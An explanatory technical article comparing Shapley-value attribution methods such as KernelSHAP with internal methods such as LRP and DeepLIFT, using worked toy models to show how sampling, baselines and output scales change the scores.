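# Shapley-value explanations and internal attribution: what each measures and where they disagree

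## What attribution scores are, and what each kind of method reads

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution is a list of signed numbers, one for each part of the input, and each number measures how much that part raised or lowered the output. Developers use attributions to debug models, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a retinal scan led a network to its diagnosis.

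Two families of method produce these lists. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), queries the model repeatedly with parts of the input replaced. It then divides the resulting changes in output among the parts of the input, using a rule from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a joint payoff among players. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and its relatives work backwards from the output through the network's layers to the input. The two lists have the same length and often the same units. They are sometimes two estimates of one quantity, but they can also measure different things about the same model, and the numbers alone don't show what each method measured.

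### The prediction, the features and the baseline

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) begins with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. Her chance of survival is 32% when nothing is known about her. A simple probabilistic classifier raises it to 67% given that she is female, adult and travelling third class. The attribution gives her sex a large positive score, her third-class ticket a negative score, and her being an adult a slightly negative score.

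An attribution explains one score at a time, so someone has to choose which one. Here it is the probability of survival, but it could equally be the probability of death. Larger models offer more choices. An image classifier produces a score for every class, and a language model produces one for every candidate next token (a word or piece of a word). The features are the parts of the input, such as table columns, pixels or tokens. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied its method to an English-to-German translation system, attributing the probability of each German token to the English tokens. It attributed "morgen" mostly to "morning".

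The 32% is the point of comparison. A baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, against which a method measures contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For images they use an all-black picture, and for text they replace the words with all-zero vectors. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use the background frequencies of the four letters, or average over shuffled copies of the sequence. They advise anyone choosing a baseline to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

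Once a baseline is chosen, the simplest attribution method is leave-one-out (LOO), which removes one feature, keeps all the others, and records how much the output changes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate its flaw with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the value at 1, so both inputs score zero and neither gets credit for the result. White-box methods can fail in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, removing either one doesn't change the output, and the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with a small change in an input) is also zero.

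The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a feature's effect over every order in which the features could join. In the OR example, the first feature to join produces the whole change in the output, and each feature is first in half the orders, so they split the credit equally. The total credit depends on the baseline. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the average result over all four possible inputs, which is 3/4, so the total is 1/4 and each input gets 1/8. If the baseline were "0 OR 0", each would get 1/2.

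Both of those answers satisfy completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, but LOO's two zeros don't. Completeness is easy to check and matters most when someone uses the score as a quantity, as with a model that sets insurance premiums, but it is a weak guarantee. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) constructs a split that sums correctly but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so when the classifier reports a cat, no pixel can count as evidence against a cat. The paper's own method, LRP, divides up the prediction itself instead of its difference from a baseline prediction. The two totals are equal when the baseline prediction is zero.

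### What a method reads and what its answer depends on

These methods are usually sorted by the access they need to the model. Black-box methods use only the inputs submitted to the model and the outputs it returns, while white-box methods use the network's weights, gradients or activations (the values its neurons take on a given input). A customer who can reach a model only through a web interface therefore can't run a white-box method on it.

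Access doesn't settle what the resulting numbers are about, though. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input while differing in their weights and connections. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it gives two such networks the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues test this on a pair of very small networks. ReLU stands for the standard operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

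- Network A: ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- Network B: ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

For non-negative inputs, networks A and B both compute max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂). The only difference is that network A subtracts the 1 at the last neuron, where the two inputs meet, while network B subtracts it on x₁'s own branch. Both return 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Besides LOO, KernelSHAP and LRP, the table includes integrated gradients (IG), which adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from baseline activations back through the layers.

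| Method | What it reads | Network A: x₁, x₂ | Network B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | outputs | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (its "Rescale" rule) | activations and weights | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP (shares in proportion to each input's weighted activation, ignoring constants) | activations and weights | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

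KernelSHAP could hardly do otherwise. It sees only outputs, and the outputs are identical.

IG needs gradients, so by access it is a white-box method. But a gradient is a property of the function and is the same however the network computes that function, so IG's scores depend only on the function and, like KernelSHAP's, on the baseline. One could estimate IG from queries alone, by changing each input slightly and measuring the output, but using gradients from inside the network is much faster. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 gradient calls usually suffice. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, replacing each gradient call with one query per pixel would take between 200,000 and 3 million queries.

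DeepLIFT and LRP give different attributions for the two networks. In network A, the number going into the last neuron rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, a change of 2, but the neuron's output rises only from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the changes that pass through this neuron, so x₁'s change of 3 becomes 1.5 and x₂'s change of −1 becomes −0.5. In network B, the threshold has already reduced x₁'s change by 1 on its own branch, and the last neuron passes on both changes in full, which leaves 2 and −1. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule of calculus, which holds for gradients but in general fails for the finite differences that DeepLIFT and LRP use instead.

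Papers disagree about which methods have implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that have it, and DeepLIFT and LRP among those that lack it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, marks DeepLIFT as invariant under the Rescale rule and LRP as invariant under its standard rules. The Rescale row above shows two different attributions for one function, so the survey's DeepLIFT entry can't be right as a general statement. The same pair of networks also poses a problem for its LRP entry.

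Sundararajan and colleagues think it is a fault for attributions to depend on the wiring. Training might settle on either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on an arbitrary starting point, and they see no reason why the credit given to a pixel should change as a result. That seems right if the question is which inputs the output responds to, but less clearly right if the question is how this particular network gets its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations. A method with implementation invariance will, by design, never distinguish between them. DeepLIFT and LRP sometimes will, but their scores don't describe the wiring, since a user who sees only "2, −1" can't tell from those numbers where the subtraction happened.

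### Two senses of "internal attribution"

The term "internal attribution" is used in two senses. It can mean scoring the inputs by passing a score back through the network's layers, as LRP and DeepLIFT do, which gives the user a number for each pixel or token. It can also mean scoring the internals themselves, so that each neuron, filter or attention head gets a number for its part in the prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe two methods of this second kind. Conductance extends IG to hidden neurons, and Neuron Shapley applies the Shapley value with neurons or filters as the players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko mention earlier work from 2004, in which Keinan and colleagues used the Shapley value to locate functions in biological and artificial networks.

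One run of LRP can score both a model's internal components and its input. It works back from the prediction to the input, assigning a relevance to every neuron it passes. The intermediate relevances serve as component scores, while those at the input form a heatmap. In each layer, the relevances sum to the prediction.

A pixel's attribution score doesn't describe a network's internals, even when the method reads them to compute it. Barez and colleagues write that input attribution methods indicate which features matter for a prediction but not necessarily how the model processes them. They add that the same techniques can score internal representations, where they begin to overlap with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings. Shapley values can also score internal components. For example, Neuron Shapley applies the same averaging as KernelSHAP to neurons, but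 computing it requires access to the network so that neurons can be switched off.

### Origins, and what the SHAP name covers

Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, introduced the Shapley value to game theory, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain single predictions of arbitrary classifiers, with a sampling scheme to reduce computation. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a family of measures for auditing automated decisions, and part of their method estimates Shapley values in nearly the same way as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's. White-box methods began separately, in image classification, when Bach and colleagues published LRP in July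 2015. A first version of DeepLIFT followed in May 2016 with *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). That November *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended Štrumbelj and Kononenko's approach to cover a range of other methods, and in 2017 IG, the fuller DeepLIFT and SHAP all appeared. Sundararajan and colleagues note that IG also has a basis in game theory, since it matches a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

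*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the name SHAP broadly, defining SHAP values as a target and offering several ways to approximate them. KernelSHAP and the older Shapley sampling values method work on any model by querying it. Four other methods exploit knowledge of a particular type of model. LinearSHAP, for instance, reads a linear model's coefficients and multiplies each by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

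Later work added more methods, which differ in what they read and in what their scores depend on. GradientSHAP averages IG over baselines drawn from the data, so it reads gradients but gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. TreeSHAP reads the structure of an ensemble of decision trees, which lets it compute Shapley values exactly and fast. One of its modes also uses the trees' splits to fill in for absent features, so two ensembles that always make the same predictions can receive different scores.

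DeepSHAP is the SHAP method most likely to mislead. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it as averaging DeepLIFT over several baselines, and the result only approximates Shapley values. With the single baseline (0, 0) and the Rescale rule, DeepSHAP is the same as DeepLIFT, so on network B it gives x₁ a score of 2, while KernelSHAP gives it 1.5. A paper could report either number as "the SHAP value of x₁". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* describes SHAP as implementation invariant, but this applies to KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values on a fixed baseline, not to DeepSHAP. Readers who see "SHAP values" in a paper about a neural network therefore need to know which estimator was used before they can tell whether a differently wired network computing the same function would have received the same scores.

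## Computing Shapley values from queries alone

KernelSHAP explains a prediction by treating it as a cooperative game in which the features are the players. A coalition is a subset of the features that keep their actual values while the rest count as absent. The value function v gives the model's output for each coalition. There are different ways to represent an absent feature, and the simplest is to set it to its baseline value.

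Take a toy model that scores how much a photograph looks like a study. It has three features, each equal to 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it isn't:

f = 3·book + 2·book·desk·lamp

A book is worth 3 by itself. A desk and a lamp are worth nothing without a book, but all three together earn a bonus of 2. Suppose the photograph shows all three, and the baseline is an empty room with every feature at 0. There are eight coalitions:

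| Present | Value |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| book | 3 |
| desk | 0 |
| lamp | 0 |
| book, desk | 3 |
| book, lamp | 3 |
| desk, lamp | 0 |
| book, desk, lamp | 5 |

The output rises by 5 between the empty room and the photograph, and an attribution has to divide that 5 among the three objects.

### The Shapley formula and its axioms

With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

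The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of the M! possible orderings of the M features in which the features ahead of i are exactly the members of S. There are |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! such orderings. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S.

In the toy model, the book, desk and lamp can join in six orders. The book adds 3 when it joins first or second, and 5 when it joins last. It takes each position in two of the six orders, so its average is 11/3. The desk and lamp each add 2 when they join last and nothing otherwise, so each averages 2/3. The three averages sum to 5.

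Leave-one-out measures only what each object contributes when it is added last. It gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, which sum to 9 because it counts the bonus of 2 three times. The total credit is therefore too high here, whereas it was too low in the "1 OR 1" example. Each number still correctly measures the effect of removing that object alone. For example, taking the lamp out of this photograph would lower the score by 2.

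Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** this is completeness, with the full coalition as the prediction and the empty one as the baseline prediction.
- **Symmetry:** two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- **Null player:** a player that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
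- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each player's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

We can solve the toy model from the axioms without listing orders. Additivity lets us split it into 3·book and 2·book·desk·lamp. In the first part, the desk and the lamp are null players, so by efficiency the book gets all 3. In the second part, the three objects are interchangeable, so they get 2/3 each.

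Lundberg and Lee restated the result for explanation methods. They considered explanations that are small linear models, with a constant plus one score for each feature that is present, and required three properties. Local accuracy is the same as completeness, with the constant as the baseline prediction. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as it does in another, its score in the first model must not be lower. They proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties.

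They conclude that any method of this additive form that isn't based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. But the theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which means that someone has already decided how to treat absent features. If the baseline is a room that already has a desk in it, the same model and photograph give the book 4, the desk 0 and the lamp 1. Those scores also sum to 5 and satisfy every axiom. The axioms determine a single set of scores for each value function, but they don't determine which value function to use.

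### KernelSHAP step by step

The formula needs the value of all 2^M coalitions. KernelSHAP gets at the same numbers through a regression, which can make do with a sample of them:

1. Draw a set of coalitions, each recorded as a row of ones (present) and zeros (absent).
2. For each coalition, build an input that keeps the actual values of the present features and fills in the absent ones from the baseline. If the baseline is a set of background examples, build one input per example.
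3. Query the model on these inputs. Average the outputs over the background examples to get v(S).
4. Give each coalition a weight, known as the Shapley kernel:

   π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

   where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
5. Find the scores φ that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(S) [ v(∅) + Σ φᵢ − v(S) ]², where the inner sum covers the features in S.

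The kernel's denominator is zero for the empty and the full coalition, so their weights are infinite. In practice, this means the constant must equal v(∅) exactly and the scores must sum exactly to v(all) − v(∅). The regression then fits the remaining coalitions as closely as possible under these two constraints.

With three features, a coalition of one has weight 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, and a coalition of two has weight 2/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3. All six weights are equal, so they drop out of the problem. The desk and the lamp play identical roles, so let each have the score d. The sum constraint then makes the book's score 5 − 2d. The errors on the six coalitions are:

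- book: (5 − 2d) − 3 = 2 − 2d
- desk, and likewise lamp: d
- book and desk, and likewise book and lamp: (5 − d) − 3 = 2 − d
- desk and lamp: 2d

Their squares sum to 12 − 16d + 12d², which is smallest at d = 2/3. The book gets 5 − 4/3 = 11/3, the same value the orderings gave.

With these scores, the linear model predicts 4/3 for a room with a desk and a lamp but no book, while the real model gives 0. Shapley values add up correctly for the full photograph, but adding up a few of them doesn't reliably predict the output for part of it.

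The weights are equal only when there are three features. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of any given coalition of five. Many implementations draw coalitions with probability proportional to their kernel weight, then count each draw equally in the regression.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, also switches features off, queries the model and fits a weighted linear model to the results. But it uses a rule of thumb to weight each altered input by how close it is to the original, usually adds a penalty that favours simpler explanations, and imposes neither constraint. Lundberg and Lee show that with those choices the regression doesn't recover the Shapley values. An ordinary regression on all eight coalitions of the toy model, with equal weights and no constraints, illustrates the kind of error that can result. It gives scores of 3.5,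 0.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, so it predicts 4 for the photograph, while the model's output is 5. The SHAP library can also add a penalty to KernelSHAP, so a user who wants Shapley values should check that it is off.

### Sampling error

Twenty features have about a million coalitions, and thirty have about a billion. With more than about fifteen features, most users sample coalitions, so the scores depend on which ones they draw.

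In the toy model, if the budget covers only two of the six middle coalitions, the ranking depends on which two are drawn. If the draw is "book" and "desk", the fit gives the book 3, the desk 0 and the lamp 2. If it is "book" and "lamp", the desk and the lamp swap scores. If it is "book, desk" and "book, lamp", the book gets 1 and the other two get 2 each, so the book comes last. The model, the photograph and the baseline are the same in all three runs. KernelSHAP also forces each set of scores to sum to exactly 5, so a completeness check can't detect this kind of error.

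Some of the error could be bias, meaning that the estimates would be off even when averaged over many runs. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, checked this by explaining one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times. Almost all of the error was variance, the scatter from run to run, and the bias was negligible. They also derived a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but they recommend the original. Across four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

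Variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many queries. Covert and Lee prove this for the unbiased version and observe it for the original. They use this relationship to put confidence intervals on the scores and to forecast how long a run will take. They also propose stopping once the largest standard deviation is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

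#### Better ways to sample

Pairing every sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features, improves KernelSHAP with little extra computation. Covert and Lee found that pairing made it about nine times faster on average. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) later explained why in *PolySHAP*. They proved that KernelSHAP with pairing gives exactly the same estimates as a richer regression that also includes a term for every pair of features, without having to fit those terms.

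Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general explanation. Shapley values depend only on the differences between each coalition's value and its complement's. In the toy model, adding 10 to the value of "book" and to the value of "desk, lamp" would not change any object's score. The extra 10 would distort the estimated scores if a sample included only one of these coalitions, but pairing includes both, so it cancels.

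Another improvement changes how KernelSHAP samples coalitions. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, but KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions. Musco and Witter (2024) propose Leverage SHAP in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. It picks a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. These sampling odds match the leverage scores of the regression, a standard measure of how much each row matters to the fit. The regression weights then correct for the changed odds, so the target stays the same.

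They tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets, using tree models with known exact Shapley values. With ten queries per feature, it cut the error by about half on average compared with the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which already uses pairing and avoids repeated draws. On the Communities dataset, the mean squared error relative to the size of the true scores was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the library's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots give typical errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the length of the true score vector. Even a 12% error could easily reorder features with similar scores.

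The error also depends on the model. If every feature contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, a linear fit would be perfect and a small sample would give the exact answer. Musco and Witter find that the error grows as the best linear fit gets worse, so models with strong interactions between features need more queries.

Newer estimators fit something more flexible than a straight line. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared about ten methods with a budget of roughly 100 queries per feature. The table below gives the mean squared error of four of them on four of the datasets, as a multiple of the error of their own method, OddSHAP:

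| Estimator | DistilBERT (14 features) | Cancer (30) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling (averages over random orders) | 13 | 26 | 60 | 21 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1.7 | 7.6 | 11 | 5.8 |
| RegressionMSR (fits boosted trees, then corrects the result) | 0.7 | 71 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| OddSHAP (fits selected interactions, using only the differences that matter) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

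All four methods estimate the same Shapley values and would reach them with enough queries. At this number of queries, their errors differ by a factor of up to 71, so the choice of estimator can change the published scores. No method is best in every case, but RegressionMSR does best on DistilBERT, a small language model.

Theoretical bounds are weaker evidence than the measured errors about which sampling scheme is best. Musco and Witter proved that Leverage SHAP can get close to the best possible fit with a number of queries proportional to n log n, for n features. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives sufficient sample sizes on the order of n log² n for Leverage SHAP and n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP. For the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, though, *Adalina* (2026) derives a bound of the same order with and without leverage scores.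 These are all upper limits on the number of queries a method might need, so a smaller limit doesn't prove that a method is better.

### Rankings that change between runs

Most people read an attribution as a ranked list, and rankings can be less stable than the scores behind them. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same models and inputs, drawing a new set of 100 background examples each time. For one loan that a credit model rejected with high confidence, the top three features in the first run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second run, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

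The problem was worst on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers with ten features. For one neural network, two runs disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the top feature on average also ranked first in 96–97% of individual runs. Yet when disagreement was measured by the straight-line distance between score vectors, essentially no pair of runs passed the threshold for serious disagreement. When several features have nearly equal scores, tiny changes can reorder them.

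On Give Me Some Credit, the results varied between runs because the background set changed, and with it the value function, so each run was computing a slightly different quantity. Coalition sampling can't be the reason, because ten features have 1,024 coalitions and the study's budget of 1,024 was enough to cover them all. More coalitions wouldn't have helped. In the loan example, both causes could be at work, because that dataset has sixteen features and so 65,536 coalitions.

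Compressing the background data into a few cluster averages makes repeated runs agree much more closely, but it also changes the values being estimated. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 78–90% of the explanations made this way had top three features that differed substantially from those obtained with the full training data. Fixing the random seed has a similar drawback, because it makes a result repeatable but no more accurate.

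More background examples also require more queries. With 100 examples and 1,024 coalitions, one explanation takes about 100,000 model evaluations. Hwang and colleagues needed roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once.

Anyone publishing KernelSHAP scores should therefore report the number of coalitions and how they sampled them, the number and source of background examples, and how much each score varied across repeated runs. If the result is a ranking, they should also report how often each feature kept its rank. Doing some reruns with a fixed background and others with a redrawn one helps, because using more coalitions removes only the variation that appears with a fixed background. The reruns also help in comparing KernelSHAP with a white-box method. If the two methods differ by less than KernelSHAP varies between runs, there is no disagreement to explain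 yet. With fifteen or fewer features, it is often simplest to query every coalition (at most 32,768), which eliminates error from coalition sampling.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes two procedures that keep sampling until they can identify the top K features at a chosen error rate. The one that uses KernelSHAP gave more stable rankings than the one that samples orderings, but sometimes failed to finish. Some failures of this kind are unavoidable. For example, the desk and the lamp in the toy model are exactly tied, so no amount of sampling will separate them.

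### Grouping features

Another way to reduce the number of queries is to use fewer players. A 100-word paragraph has about 10³⁰ coalitions if each word is a player, but only 64 if the players are its six sentences. Image explanations often group neighbouring pixels into patches for the same reason.

However, grouping players creates a different game, which can have different Shapley values. Suppose we merge the desk and the lamp into a single player called "furniture". The book now adds 3 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so it gets 4, and the furniture gets 1. Before the merger, the book got 11/3, and the desk and the lamp got 4/3 between them. The model and the photograph are the same, but the bonus of 2 is now split two ways instead of three. Explanations that use different groupings can therefore disagree even without sampling error, and a sentence's score is not, in general,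 the sum of its words' scores.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) offers a compromise for language models. It slides a small window along the features, computes Shapley values inside the window while keeping everything outside present, and averages the results. For 20 features and a window of three, this takes at most 144 queries, compared with about a million for the full calculation. However, the method loses efficiency, the property that the values sum to the true total. On the toy model, a window of two gives 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 6. This is still too high, but closer to the true total than leave-one-out's 9.

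### When the model returns only text

So far we have assumed that a query returns a number. Many commercial language models return only text, so the user has to convert that text into a number before computing Shapley values.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the term "scalarizers" for functions that turn a model's output into a number. If the service gives the model's score for every token in its vocabulary, the natural choice is to remove part of the prompt and measure how likely the model still is to write the original answer, by averaging the log probability over the answer's tokens. Some services list probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step, which is often not enough because the original token may drop off the list once part of the prompt is gone. The user then knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one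 listed. If the service returns only text, the user can instead measure how similar the new answer is to the original.

Naudot and colleagues do this with a medical example. They give GPT-4.1-mini a list of symptoms, ask for the likely disease, and treat each symptom as a player. A second, smaller model turns each answer into a vector, and the value of a coalition is how similar its answer's vector is to the original answer's. A symptom's score then measures how much it affects the similarity of the text, which isn't the same as its effect on the diagnosis. Leaving out a symptom might change the wording a lot without changing the disease, or change the disease named and nothing else.

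Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can have different values on different calls. In the Shapley formula, most coalitions appear many times, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus sign, and efficiency depends on these terms cancelling. If the program queries the model afresh each time, they don't cancel, and the scores no longer sum to the right total. Naudot and colleagues fix this by storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it. This also saves money, because ten symptoms then require 1,024 calls instead of 10,240.

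The stored answers are still random draws, though, and a new set would give different scores that add up just as exactly. KernelSHAP has the same weakness, since it forces the scores to sum to the difference between single recorded values for the full and empty prompts. Reducing the noise requires querying each coalition several times and averaging the results, which multiplies the number of queries again.

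Noise of this kind can look like a real difference between models. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect five language models on multiple-choice questions. A coalition's value was 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. Each question got 200 sampled coalitions, which gave the regression two yes-or-no results for every score it had to estimate.

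The scores are tiny. In the main version of the prompt, the five most influential adjectives for GPT-4o-mini had average scores between −0.008 and 0.008. If a model's answers were coin tosses, unaffected by any adjective, a regression on 200 coalitions would still produce scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in either direction for each question. Averaging over the study's 285 questions would shrink these to about 0.01 or less. Real answers are less erratic than coin tosses, so the actual noise is probably lower, but it could still make up a large part of the measured scores.

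Malmqvist found almost no correlation between the adjective rankings of models from different developers, with values such as 0.12 and −0.04. The rankings of the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, which is too high to be luck with 100 adjectives, so the scores contain some signal. But noise pushes correlations towards zero, so models from different developers may respond to adjectives more alike than these figures suggest. Rerunning the analysis on a single model would show how much noise lowers the correlations. If that model's two rankings also correlate weakly, the differences between developers are at least partly sampling error.

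## Choosing the output, the baseline and the meaning of an absent feature

Enough queries will remove the sampling error from KernelSHAP, but the quantity it estimates still depends on three choices: the output to explain, the baseline to compare it with, and what replaces an absent feature in the model's input. Software usually makes all three by default. Changing any of them can reorder the features, and sometimes flip the sign of a score, even though the model and the input stay the same.

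### Probability, log-odds or a decision

Most classifiers compute a score on an unbounded scale and then convert it to a probability. For a yes-or-no question, the score is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%.

Probabilities are easier to read than log-odds. A score of 0.1 means ten percentage points, and a bank that uses the probability to forecast defaults needs its explanations in that unit. But probabilities change little near 0 and 1. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes a hospital triage note with two redundant warning signs. Removing one of them lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%.

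On the log-odds scale, evidence still counts however certain the model already is, but scores no longer convert to a fixed number of percentage points. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% by 23 points and a probability of 99% by less than one point.

The scale hardly mattered for ranking single words when Delaunay compared KernelSHAP on the probability and log-odds scales, using the same queries for both. The tests used "decision models", language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Delaunay planted rules in the instructions so that the right answer was known in advance. One rule told the model to mark a routine note as an emergency if it contained either of two code words. In all 56 tests where the model obeyed a rule with two or three interchangeable code words, both versions ranked those words at the top. When the rule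 required both of two words, the probability version found every required word and the log-odds version found 98%.

It mattered more for interactions, which are scores for pairs of words that show whether the two reinforce or duplicate each other. This table gives the share of tests in which the pair scores fully recovered the planted rule:

| Planted rule | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
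| Either of two words | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 57% | 89% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 92% |

When one code word already raises the probability to 99%, the differences in probability that would reveal the rule are tiny, and log-odds magnify them. But log-odds also magnify differences between probabilities near zero, which are mostly noise. If the rule needs both words, most coalitions have probabilities in that range. Each row is based on fewer than 30 tests, and the gap in the last row amounts to about two tests.

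Even in a simple model, a feature can get a positive score on one scale and a negative score on the other, as Kumar and Chandran (2021) show in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* Suppose a model's log-odds are 2 + x, and the background data contain x = −2, 0 and 2 equally often. For an input of x = −0.2, the log-odds are 1.8 against an average of 2, so x gets a score of −0.2. The probability is 85.8% against an average of 78.8%, so x gets a score of plus 7 percentage points. The curve from log-odds to probability flattens near the top, so the background case at x = −2 lowers the average probability more than the case at x = 2 raises it.

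Spreading the background out to −4, 0 and 4 raises the probability score to 19 points, although the average of x is unchanged. The log-odds score stays at −0.2. The signs differ because the scores are averaged over the background. With a single baseline input, they couldn't differ in a model like this one, since anything that raises the log-odds also raises the probability.

Kumar and Chandran also consider a third output, the decision itself, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It matches the question a refused applicant would ask. But it jumps at the threshold, so two applicants with nearly identical details on opposite sides of it can get very different explanations.

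### One class, two classes or a whole answer

With more than two classes, explaining the raw score of one class can be misleading. The class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a feature that adds 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. That feature would still get an attribution of 5 in an explanation of the "cat" score.

Explaining the difference between two class scores removes whatever they have in common and answers a more specific question, such as why the model scored "cat" above "dog". It requires no extra queries, because additivity lets the user subtract one class's attribution from the other's. The user has to know which alternative class is worth comparing.

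Delaunay instead uses the log-odds of the predicted class against all other classes combined. In one triage example, the model assigns 89.6% to "immediate", 6.1% to "urgent" and 4.3% to "non-urgent". The log-odds of "immediate" are 2.2 against both alternatives combined and 2.7 against "urgent" alone. A word that only moved probability from "urgent" to "non-urgent" would get no credit under the first measure and positive credit under the second.

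With a language model, the output to explain can similarly be one token or the whole answer. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. So if every query scores the same fixed answer, the attribution for the whole answer is the sum of the attributions for its tokens. The whole answer is the natural target when its meaning is spread across many tokens, as in a summary.

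Averaging over a whole answer gives filler words as much weight as the words that matter. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and replies "The capital is Paris". The word "France" in the question matters mainly for the last word of the reply, so averaging over all four words cuts its score to about a quarter. Explaining "Paris" alone keeps the full effect, but the explanation takes "The capital is" as given and leaves out whatever led the model to start that way.

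### Zero, the mean or real data

Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines: all zeros, the average input, a sample of real data, and specially built references such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence.

A baseline of zero takes little compute and is repeatable, and it makes sense when zero means that nothing is there, as in the photograph of the study. In a table of loan applicants, though, no real applicant has an age of zero and an income of zero. A feature whose actual value equals its baseline value also always scores zero, because swapping one for the other changes nothing. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even in a picture of a black cat. IG has the same problem.

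An average-input baseline highlights what is unusual about a case and, like a zero baseline, needs only one model query per coalition. But the average may not resemble any real input. If home ownership is coded as 0 or 1 and 40% of applicants own their homes, the average input has a value of 0.4, which never occurs in the training data.

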